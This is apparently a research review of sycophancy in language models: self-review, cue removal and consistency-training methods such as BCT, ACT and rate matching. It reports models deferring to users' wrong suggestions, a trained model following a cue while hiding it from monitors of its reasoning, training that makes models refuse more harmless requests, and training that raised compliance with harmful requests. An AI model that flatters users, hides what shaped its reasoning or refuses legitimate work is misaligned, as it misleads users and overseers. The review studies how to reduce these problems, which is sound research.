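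The researchers also tested three word games. Average scores across the models rose in all three, but Haiku's score fell in Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess several target words. Haiku replaced its first clue on about 99% of turns, so it hardly separated good clues from bad ones when reviewing them.

Within BBEH, models gained more from a review on tasks where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. This figure is only indicative, because two other language models rated how verifiable each task was. Still, it suggests that a review would be more likely to catch a mimicked answer to a sum than a mimicked opinion about a family quarrel, where the model has nothing definite to check.

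### The arithmetic of repeated review

Let a be a model's accuracy before a review, b the share of right answers that the review breaks, and f the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after the review is:

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a is 80%, b is 10% and f is 20%. The first review breaks 8 of the 80 right answers and repairs 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. A second review lowers it to 73.2% and a third to 71.2%. If the reviews continue, accuracy approaches:

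f ÷ (f + b) = 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 66.7%

This model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, but its accuracy still falls because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A model with the same rates that started at 50% would rise to 55% after one review and approach the same 66.7% limit with repeated reviews. A review therefore raises accuracy only if the model starts below its long-run limit.

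Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. They estimated b and f from one review and used them to predict accuracy over five reviews. The predictions closely matched the results. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same formula to study repeated attempts at an answer.

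The formula assumes that b and f stay constant across reviews. That is more plausible in the experiments by Yang and colleagues than in an ordinary chat, because their models saw only the latest answer in each round, not the whole history. Even then, b and f could change because questions differ in difficulty. In the example above, the 8 broken answers might be the only fragile ones, and the 4 repaired answers the only ones the model can repair. If those 12 answers then stayed the same, accuracy would remain at 76% however many reviews followed. We can't tell from the first review whether accuracy will stay there or keep changing as the formula predicts.

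*BiVerify* (2026), a method for checking mathematical answers in both directions, gives some evidence that corrections can last. It corrected 288 wrong answers at some point during its checks, and 261 of them were still correct at the end. Because this is a specialised procedure, a plain request to "check again" may do much worse.

### When the revision repeats the mistake

A model can explain how it broke a rule and then break it again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The models could invent items or adapt existing trick questions, but were not allowed to copy known test items.

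Other language models graded the items. When an item failed, the model that wrote it explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. But the models revised only failed items, so a revision could never make a valid item invalid, and b in the formula was zero by design. Even a second attempt without this reflection could not have lowered the share.

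Among the revisions that failed, 85.4% repeated the same kind of violation. Some repetition would happen by chance, because a few kinds of violation were very common. The researchers estimated this chance rate at 74.7% by shuffling the violations at random. The models therefore repeated themselves about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

In one session, o4-mini's reasoning included the ban on copying and the false statement that a famous puzzle about lily pads wasn't part of the test. The model then submitted the same puzzle again on its second attempt. Simply asking for replacements worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Reasoning models showed no advantage, although all eight models are from 2025 or earlier.

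A small model may fail to correct an answer even when told that it is wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Each model wrote a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then tried the question again with the hint but without the answer. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. A model reviewing its own work has to find the mistake, work out what caused it and use that information in the revision. These models struggled even with their wrong answers already identified.

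### Settling on an answer doesn't make it right

After several reviews, a model often stops making significant changes. This doesn't show that it has found the right answer, because the formula above gives a stable accuracy for almost any b and f. If each review made 30% of right answers wrong and corrected 10% of wrong ones, accuracy would settle at 25%.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, studied repeated self-correction in tasks such as removing toxic language and avoiding social stereotypes. In every round, they gave the model the same general instruction, such as to keep its answer unbiased. Performance improved and then levelled off, usually after one round on multiple-choice questions and after about six rounds when the model had to write text without toxic language.

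They also gave Zephyr-7B, a small open model, immoral instructions in every round and measured how closely its internal activations matched a direction associated with non-toxic text. The activations settled toward the toxic side. When most rounds had moral instructions and a few had immoral ones, a single immoral instruction immediately moved the activations toward toxicity, despite the moral instructions before it.

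Convergence here means that the model has become consistent with what is repeated in the conversation. That is useful if the instruction is good, but if a user's mistaken belief remains in the conversation during every review, the model could also become more consistent with the mistake. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's uncertainty fell over the rounds, so a confident final answer would be poor evidence that the reviews had worked.

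One possible safeguard is to run the whole loop several times and take the most common final answer. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) reports that this can find the right answer even when reviews turn right answers wrong more often than they correct wrong ones, because the wrong answers differ from run to run and the right one can still be the most common. A user's cue undermines this safeguard, because the wrong runs may all give the answer the user named and outnumber the correct ones.

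### What a reviewer in the same conversation still sees

When a model reviews an answer in the same conversation, the user's opinion is still in its context, and attention heads can draw on it during the critique just as they did during the draft. If the draft followed a mistaken opinion, the model's own wrong answer is now in the context too. The attention-blocking experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that this wrong answer can keep a model from returning to the right one.

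Telling a model to disregard the cue does not remove it either. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested a strong version of this instruction on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a case that mentioned the applicant's race and gender. Then, in the same conversation, they gave the models a version that left out both and told them to imagine never having seen the original.

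Christian and Mazor compared these answers with the same model's blind answers, given when it had never seen the original case. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind ones by an average of 7.25 logits, compared with 3.85 when it simply answered the original case. For Qwen the figures were 3.81 and 1.34. The rewriting did help, since consistent favouritism toward particular groups was no longer detectable, but the models were poor at simulating their own ignorance. This test covered only race and gender. The models would probably fail in the same way with a user's opinion, but that has not been shown.

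A model may also be less critical of a text because it wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct in somebody else's. On its measure of this "blind spot", Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%. So these models could often find the error but didn't look for it without the prompt.

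Starting a new conversation should help with both problems, because the reviewer would see neither the earlier discussion nor any sign that the work is its own. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The score combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were justified.

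| Review | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1 |
| New conversation, with the original request | 23.8 |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new conversation was reliably better than a second review in the old one, but not reliably better than a single review there. Song originally claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but withdrew part of that claim after finding that one set of records couldn't be verified. The study is also a weak test of the blind spot, because the model was looking for errors that Song had planted rather than its own. No user had expressed an opinion about the work, so the study didn't measure sycophancy.

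### Removing the cue before the review

Two studies removed the user's opinion and measured the effect on sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues turned claims into questions, so that "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta" became "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable topics. The table gives estimated sycophancy on a statistical scale where lower is better and zero has no special meaning.

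| What happened before the answer | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No attempt to reduce sycophancy | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Model rewrote the claim as a question in the same conversation | 0.16 |
| Another model rewrote it, and the answering model saw only the question | −0.55 |

Rewriting worked better than an instruction, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original. We would expect this order if the visible claim causes much of the problem. But part of the benefit may come from the scoring. The judges looked for things like excessive agreement and flattery, and a model has little to agree with once the user's view is removed. The topics had no clear answers, so we can't tell from the lower scores whether the replies became more accurate.

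Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up, and always showed the model both parties' full accounts. They changed only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side", so missing details couldn't explain a change of verdict, as they could in the two-sided test by Cheng and colleagues.

When a position was labelled as the user's, GPT-4.1's support for it rose by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds of siding with it by about 11,000. Qwen's support rose by 16.10 logits. Instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias but barely reduced Qwen's. However, an instruction not to be sycophantic instead made GPT-4.1 favour the other party by 5.94 logits.

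The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that had read the same accounts under neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced sycophancy more than any instruction did. Some sycophancy remained because the models were more willing to accept the copy's verdict when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts for the user and 76% of those against.

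Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, but the gap could have another explanation. The model making the final decision could still see which side was the user's, so the label could have influenced it as before. Using the blind verdict directly would remove that influence. Leaving the procedure to the model is less promising, because the models rarely chose to consult a blind copy about a dispute and often left out necessary information when they did.

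Another approach takes less computation and keeps the cue but varies it. *SWAY* (2026) had models consider in their reasoning how they would answer both if the user had suggested that a claim was true and if the user had suggested it was false. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most of the models tested, whereas telling them not to be sycophantic had no effect or made it worse. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku overcorrected and began to favor the opposite of what the user suggested.

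Outside evidence can give the reviewer information that the user's opinion didn't influence. For example, whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what the user believes about the code. Other sources are less independent. If the user suggests B and the model searches the web for "evidence that the answer is B", the user's opinion has already influenced what the model will find.

All of these remedies can deprive the model of useful information. Hiding a guess from the reviewer prevents it from following a wrong one, but also from benefiting from a right one. Ideally, a rewriter would delete "I think it's B" and keep "the label on the tank says hydrogen", since the second remark is evidence. To do this, it must tell opinions from reasons, which the reviewing model supposedly can't do. It might be safer for the model to answer first without seeing the user's view and then examine the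 user's reasons, as long as it has to justify any change to its answer.

None of these experiments directly tests repeated self-review as a remedy for context-mimicking. Such a test would give a model both wrong and correct cues, have it review its answers over several rounds, and count how often it follows each kind of cue after every round. It would also need a version without cues, to show which changes came from the reviewing alone. Until researchers run such a test, the claim that repeated self-review would stop models from mimicking context is a conjecture, and studies of ordinary self-correction give little reason to expect that repetition alone would be enough.

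### Training a model to check against written principles

Developers can also use self-review during training, so that the model gives a better answer the first time. The best-known early example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). A model criticised and revised its own replies using written principles, and the developers then trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about which reply was less harmful.

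This could weaken the reward for agreement, because the model compares replies using a written principle instead of relying on human judges, who might enjoy flattery. But that model reads the same conversation, including the user's opinion, and might prefer the reply that agrees for the same reasons it would have written such a reply itself. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding the opinion from the comparing model, much as Christian and Mazor hid the labels.

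In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a reasoning model learns the text of its developer's safety policies and how to apply them in its chain of thought. Developers generate examples with the policy in the prompt, keep those that follow it well, and train the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules. The model can then check its answer against the policy even when nobody mentions it, although the user's cue is still in its context while it checks.

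A bare rule such as "don't defer to the user" can also fail in the other direction, by leading a model to reject good corrections. Frontier models did this when Shapira and colleagues gave them system prompts of this kind. The reason behind the rule is that an opinion deserves only as much weight as its source's reliability gives it. This reason is more useful than the rule alone because the model can also use it to decide when to change its mind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains many of its rules in the hope that the model will apply them sensibly to new cases. Researchers could test this approach on mimicking by training one copy of a model on the rule alone and another on the rule with its reason. If learning the reason works as intended, the second copy should resist as many wrong cues as the first and accept more of the correct ones.

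## How does consistency training work, and how much does it reduce cue following?

Consistency training uses the model's own reply to the clean prompt as the target for its reply to the cued prompt. It therefore needs no correct answers and, unlike Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment, no written principles.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give a simple example. The clean prompt asks "What is 2+2?" and offers A, which is 5, and B, which is 4. The cued prompt asks the same question but begins "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Training on this pair has three steps:

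1. The untrained model answers the clean prompt. Suppose it answers B.
2. The researchers store that reply as the target.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the stored reply when it reads the cued prompt.

This training works without anyone knowing that B is correct. If the model had answered A to the clean prompt, the same steps would train it to answer A, so the method can make a model's answers more consistent but can't correct its existing errors.

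### Matching the reply

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this procedure, known as BCT. If y is the stored reply, BCT minimises:

loss = −sum of log p(token of y | cued prompt, earlier tokens of y)

If the model gives the token "B" a probability of 0.2 after reading the cue, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11. Half of the stored replies in the original experiment contained step-by-step reasoning, so the model also learned to reason as it would have without the cue.

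Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. In each pair, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, which was sometimes correct, because the researchers wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the suggestion rather than opposed to it.

They then tested the model on new sets of questions, using the trained cue and eight others. When a cue pointed to an option, it was always a wrong one. They measured:

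cue effect = share choosing the cued option with the cue − share choosing it without

A control model received the same amount of extra training on clean prompts and its own replies to them. The table shows the cue effect in percentage points for seven of the nine cues. For the other two, "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows the share of answers that changed.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
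|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

BCT removed 86% of the trained cue's effect. Across the eight other cues, the average effect fell from 43 to 27. It also fell to 38 in the control, so some of the improvement came from extra training of any kind.

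BCT helped least with arguments and with the order of options. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copied faulty steps from the arguments, which is a different problem from favoring a named option. BCT also did not make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions. The model seems to have learned to disregard certain kinds of remarks rather than to be consistent in general.

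### Matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which changes how the model processes the prompt before it writes anything. ACT minimises:

loss = average of ‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖² over layers and shared tokens

Here h(cued) is the residual stream vector of the model being trained, at one layer and token of the cued prompt. The target, h₀(clean), is the original model's vector at the same token of the clean prompt. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. For the vectors (2, 0) and (1, 2), it is 1 + 4 = 5.

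The researchers freeze the target, so training can change only the first vector. If both could change, the network could lower the loss by making its activations alike for every prompt, which would destroy the information it needs to answer.

ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In the example, these are the question and its options, because the cue comes first. Irpan and colleagues initially compared all token positions, but training became unstable. The restriction makes ACT less effective when the cue comes at the end of a prompt, because the shared ending may then be only the marker that closes the user's message.

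An activation patching experiment, run before any training, tested whether matching activations would reduce cue following. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, replacing the cued prompt's activations with the clean prompt's at every layer and position raised the rate at which the model avoided the user's wrong option from 49% to 86%. With only layer 20 patched, the rate was 65%.

The full patch raised the model's score about as high as it could go. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these questions wrong on the clean prompt. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will pick the one the user named 13% of the time even without the cue, so the highest score it could reach is about 87%. ACT itself raised the score only to 64%.

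### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other kinds of training. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained the model to prefer its reply to the clean prompt over its reply to the cued prompt. The other was BCT with target replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues' earlier study.

The training questions came from three collections of science and reasoning problems, and the user always preferred a wrong answer. The test used MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, again with wrong suggestions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model, ran with thinking turned off. Each cell shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong option, then its accuracy on clean prompts, both in percent.

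| Model | Before training | Old replies | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
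| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT helped every model with little or no loss of accuracy. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models, but its gain on Gemini was within the margin of error and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

These gains are smaller than the 86% that Chua and colleagues reported for their trained cue. If we estimate each model's ceiling from its accuracy before training, as for Gemma 2 2B, BCT closed between 30% and 45% of the gap. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. For example, Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention layers and chose the version of each model that best balanced low sycophancy with accuracy.

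BCT and ACT also seem to work differently inside the network. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. Both methods made models refuse more jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get past safety training. BCT increased these refusals much more than ACT did, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests.

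### Why old replies can do harm

Developers often reuse training replies from an earlier model because writing and checking new ones takes work. According to Irpan and colleagues, the reused replies may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or they may come from a weaker model whose habits the new one then learns. BCT avoids both problems by having the model generate its own targets before training.

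Training on the GPT-3.5 replies lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and also made it more sycophantic. But GPT-3.5 Turbo came from a different developer and was several generations behind, so this is an extreme case. In the jailbreak experiments, the old replies came from the previous Gemma or Gemini generation. Models trained on them scored at most 1.6 points lower on MMLU than models trained with BCT, and sometimes handled harmless requests better. Training on slightly outdated replies may therefore do little harm.

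### Matching attention and MLP activity

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the same idea to the attention heads and to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The researchers defined a loss for each:

attention loss = average JSD(attention on cued prompt, attention on clean prompt)

MLP loss = average of 1 − cos(MLP activity on cued prompt, MLP activity on clean prompt)

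JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions of a head's attention over earlier tokens differ. It is 0 when they are identical. The MLP loss is also 0 when the two vectors it compares point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1.

On average across five open models, attention matching removed about 98% of the cue effect on held-out questions, and MLP matching removed about 81%. Both did better than BCT. But reducing the effect of quiz cues didn't prevent every kind of sycophancy. In Gemma 3 4B, attention matching cut the cue effect on MMLU from 51.7 percentage points to 0.5, yet the model still gave sycophantic answers to 76.6% of the questions in a separate benchmark from Anthropic. None of the consistency methods solved the problem on that benchmark.

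Gautam and colleagues also tested whether consistency training stops a model from adopting a persona. They put biographical facts, such as a birthplace, a hobby or a favourite food, before a question. Each fact was harmless, but together they described a particular person, and the model often began to answer as that person. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model (the paper refers to it as both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) on facts about Hitler, then tested it on 44 personas. The table shows the results with the largest number of facts.

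| Training | Adopted a harmful persona | Adopted a harmless persona | Safety score with harmless personas, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| MLP matching | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Attention matching | 49% | 52% | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 49% | 96 |

BCT worked equally well when the training facts described Gandhi. The model had evidently learned not to adopt the persona of whoever the context describes, whether good or bad. This is the right response to a list of facts, but not when a user explicitly asks for role-play.

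### Twenty rejections in a row

In the longest conversations that Gautam and colleagues tested, the user rejected the model's answer 20 times with neutral messages that gave no reason. Before BCT, Gemma 3 27B's replies sounded increasingly distressed, and a judge model gave its replies on maths puzzles an average frustration score of 4.50 out of 10. Training with BCT on calm base-model replies, which the researchers had edited for tone, lowered the score to 0.54.

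ACT, attention matching and MLP matching all made the problem worse. They compare activations only where the two prompts share text, but the frustration develops in the model's own replies. Gautam and colleagues explain a more basic limit of these methods in the case of text planted at the start of a reply. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a cue can't change the activations of anything before it. The same limit should apply to "Are you sure?", because the question and the model's first answer come before the objection, which leaves very little for these methods to match.

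The benefits of training against one problem sometimes extended to another. BCT on jailbreaks alone reduced the effect of a user's suggested answer by 58%, although the training included no such suggestions. But BCT on frustration left that effect almost unchanged and made the model comply with many more harmful requests. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

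### Following a cue without mentioning it

BCT may teach a model to hide a cue's influence. A reply to the clean prompt can't mention the cue, so BCT penalises any mention of it in the reply to the cued prompt. The model could satisfy part of this training by following the user's suggestion without mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, call this obfuscation. It would hide signs of undue influence from people who monitor the model's reasoning.

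Their alternative, rate matching, trains only how often the model chooses the cued option. The model answers each prompt many times with and without the cue. Each reply to the cued prompt then earns:

reward = −(p_cued − p_clean) × (T − p_cued)

Here p_cued and p_clean are the shares of replies that choose the cued option with and without the cue, and T is 1 if the reply being scored chooses that option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model chooses the option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. A reply that chooses it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and any other reply gets +0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is 0. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can still write "the user suggests B, but the calculation gives C".

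Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. They trained both models to resist arguments for wrong options, then tested them on six kinds of cue attached to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the five other cues, the two methods did equally well in Llama, but only rate matching lowered the average effect in GPT OSS.

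BCT also made the models much less likely to mention a cue when their answer had switched to the cued option. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, although they fell for the trained cue in GPT OSS. The drop under BCT supports the concern about obfuscation, but some switches would have happened by chance, especially on questions this hard. If BCT removed switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches would be due to chance, and the model would have no influence to mention. That can't be the whole explanation, because rate matching reduced Llama's switching on the untrained cues by a similar amount without the same loss of mentions.

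Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it generated 128 replies to each version of every question. That is 16,384 replies in all, so using fewer questions did not reduce the amount of computing.

### Training on the model's current replies

In BCT, the model learns from replies that it wrote before training started. It never practises recovering from the mistakes it makes during training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by having the model answer the cued prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of the new reply:

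penalty = log p(token | cued prompt) − log p₀(token | clean prompt)

The first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. Both also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. If the cue makes the model 80% likely to write "B" and the frozen copy is 4% likely to, the penalty is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.04), or about 3. The penalty is zero for a token that has the same probability in both.

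Han and colleagues tested three reasoning models on MMLU questions with wrong suggestions. On average, the models chose the suggested option 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Most of the 8.1% is probably ordinary error, since the remaining cue effect was only 1 to 3 percentage points.

One question was which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, and the user claimed that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. After BCT, Qwen3-8B recalled the relevant study and identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then chose saturated fat because the expert had. After on-policy training, it gave the correct answer.

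On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 percentage points on tests of science, instruction following and mathematics, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. This comparison may overstate the damage from BCT, since Chua and colleagues mixed ordinary instruction examples into the training and Han and colleagues don't describe doing so. On-policy training was slower, taking about 48 hours for three sycophancy runs, compared with about two and a half hours for six BCT runs.

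### What the methods need and what the tests covered

| Method | What it matches | What it needs | Longest conversation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | The written reply | One reply to each clean prompt | 20 rejections |
| ACT | The residual stream | Shared text after the cue, access to activations | 20 rejections |
| Attention matching | Where each head attends | Shared text after the cue, access to activations | 20 rejections |
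| MLP matching | Activity in the MLP blocks | Shared text after the cue, access to activations | 20 rejections |
| Rate matching | How often the model picks the cued option | Few questions, but many replies to each | A planted answer and one follow-up |
| On-policy training | Token probabilities in the model's current replies | New replies throughout training | A single message |

In all five studies, every suggested answer used in testing was wrong, so the results can't show whether a trained model still benefits from a correct one. Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues also used only wrong suggestions in training, and both tested sycophancy only in single messages.

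The evidence from multi-turn conversations is mixed. BCT made GPT-3.5 much less likely to change its answer after "Are you sure?" and slightly less likely to defend a wrong answer that researchers had planted as its own. But in Imran and colleagues' experiment, BCT made GPT OSS 20B more likely to defend a planted answer. The test with 20 rejections measured the model's manner, not whether it kept a correct answer. None of these tests had a user argue for the same wrong answer over many turns, as a mistaken user might.

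## Does consistency training teach a model when a cue deserves weight?

A model can follow fewer wrong cues by judging cues better or by paying less attention to all of them. The studies in the last section tested only wrong suggestions, so they couldn't show which had happened. Gupta and colleagues tested correct suggestions too.

The researchers trained two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. Every method used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggested answer was correct for 239 questions. The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment and published all of them, including those that failed. Of 27 scored outcomes, 14 matched the prediction.

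### Correct cues lose as much influence as wrong ones

All four methods made both models follow wrong suggestions less often. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the harmful cue following, and the other two methods removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of it and BCT removed the least.

The fairest test of selectivity used questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue. For each question, one version of the prompt suggested the correct answer and another suggested a different wrong answer. The models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions before training, and far less often afterward. Depending on the method, the rate of following correct cues fell by between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than the rate of following wrong ones.

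Gupta and colleagues also compared the two rates that the first section defined:

ratio = fall in helpful cue following ÷ fall in harmful cue following

A selective method would score 0.5 or less. The four methods scored 1.10 to 1.32 on Gemma, and three of them scored 1.24 to 1.36 on Llama. BCT scored 3.55 on Llama, mainly because it barely reduced harmful cue following there.

A ratio above 1 doesn't mean training singles out correct cues. The helpful rate covers questions the model gets wrong, where it is probably less sure of its answer and follows cues more readily, so that rate has further to fall. When both cues came with the same question, the declines were about equal.

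The researchers hadn't planned either comparison. They had predicted that every method would reduce helpful cue following in every training run, and they all did.

### Why the training leads to this result

In BCT, the target is a reply that the model wrote without seeing the cue. Let p₀(a) be the probability of answer a without the cue and p(a) its probability with the cue. The average loss on the answer is:

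average loss = −sum of p₀(a) × log p(a) over all answers

The average loss is lowest when p(a) equals p₀(a) for every answer, so a perfectly trained model would answer as if the cue weren't there. Suppose a question has two options and a cue raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.7. The average loss is 0.95 while the cue has its full effect, and 0.61 once training has brought B back to 0.3. Neither figure depends on whether B is right. The other three methods compare activations, attention patterns or answer rates, and their losses are also lowest when the cue has no effect.

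The training data gave the models no reason to trust the cue, because only 20% of the suggestions were correct, while random guessing among four options would get 25%. On the 239 questions where the suggestion was correct, the model's clean answer disagreed with it 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. In those cases, BCT trained the model to reject the correct answer.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried two other kinds of BCT target. The first used Bayes' rule to shift the model's clean answer toward the suggestion, as if the source were right 80% of the time. A confident answer would then change less than an uncertain one, which should protect correct answers if the model is usually more confident when it is right. The second used the answer key to keep the model's correct answers, replace wrong answers when the cue was right, and drop the remaining questions.

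Neither version was selective. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.45 with the Bayesian targets and 1.06 with the answer key, compared with 1.26 for ordinary BCT. Both versions preserved more of the helpful cue following than BCT did, but also removed less of the harmful cue following. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful cue following with all cue positions combined.

One possible reason is that a small model can't tell a correct suggestion from a wrong one. If so, even perfect training targets can only teach it how much to trust suggestions in general.

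Some of the benefit on Gemma didn't come from consistency. Training it on the same answers and instruction examples without the cues still produced two thirds of BCT's reduction in cue following for the trained type of cue. The same control increased cue following on Llama.

### Cues after the answer options

Every cue in training came before the question. To see whether position mattered, Gupta and colleagues tested the same cues before the question, just before the options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. Training usually helped a lot when the cue came before the options and much less when it came after them. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced harmful cue following by less than a tenth on both models, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than it had before training.

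In case later cues were harder to resist, the researchers compared only cues that the untrained model followed at similar rates before and after the answer options. ACT still removed 82% of Llama's harmful cue following when the cue came before the options, but only 17% when it came after them.

For ACT and attention matching, this fits the limit Gautam and colleagues described. A cue placed after the options can't affect how the model processes them, so what the model learned from these methods has little to correct.

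The effect of rate matching on Llama depended much less on the cue's position. The same seemed true on Gemma, but rate matching had also made Gemma answer D on 54% of clean prompts, and a model that favors D looks resistant to cues for other letters. Under a stricter count that accounted for this bias, rate matching removed only 18% of Gemma's harmful cue following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

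BCT can work on cues at the end of a prompt if the training cues appear in several places, as they did in the original recipe by Chua and colleagues. On Llama, however, training this way halved the benefit for cues at the start, and the method still wasn't selective.

This weakness matters in ordinary conversation because people often ask a question and then add their guess. A developer who tests a model only with cues in the position used in training could greatly overestimate how well it resists cues in general.

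### The cue circuit after training

The same study tested whether consistency training removes the circuit of attention heads that carries a cue to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset the circuit heads to their values on the clean prompt in cases where a cue still caused an error after training. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

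So the circuit is still there and still works. But the test covers only errors that training failed to prevent, and most of these involved types of cue that the models hadn't seen in training. It provides less evidence about what happens when a trained model resists a cue.

The researchers copied attention weights from the trained model into the original one, a block of layers at a time. With ACT and attention matching, copying either of the two blocks below the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying the layers above it reproduced at most 8%. Both training methods seem to weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the circuit.

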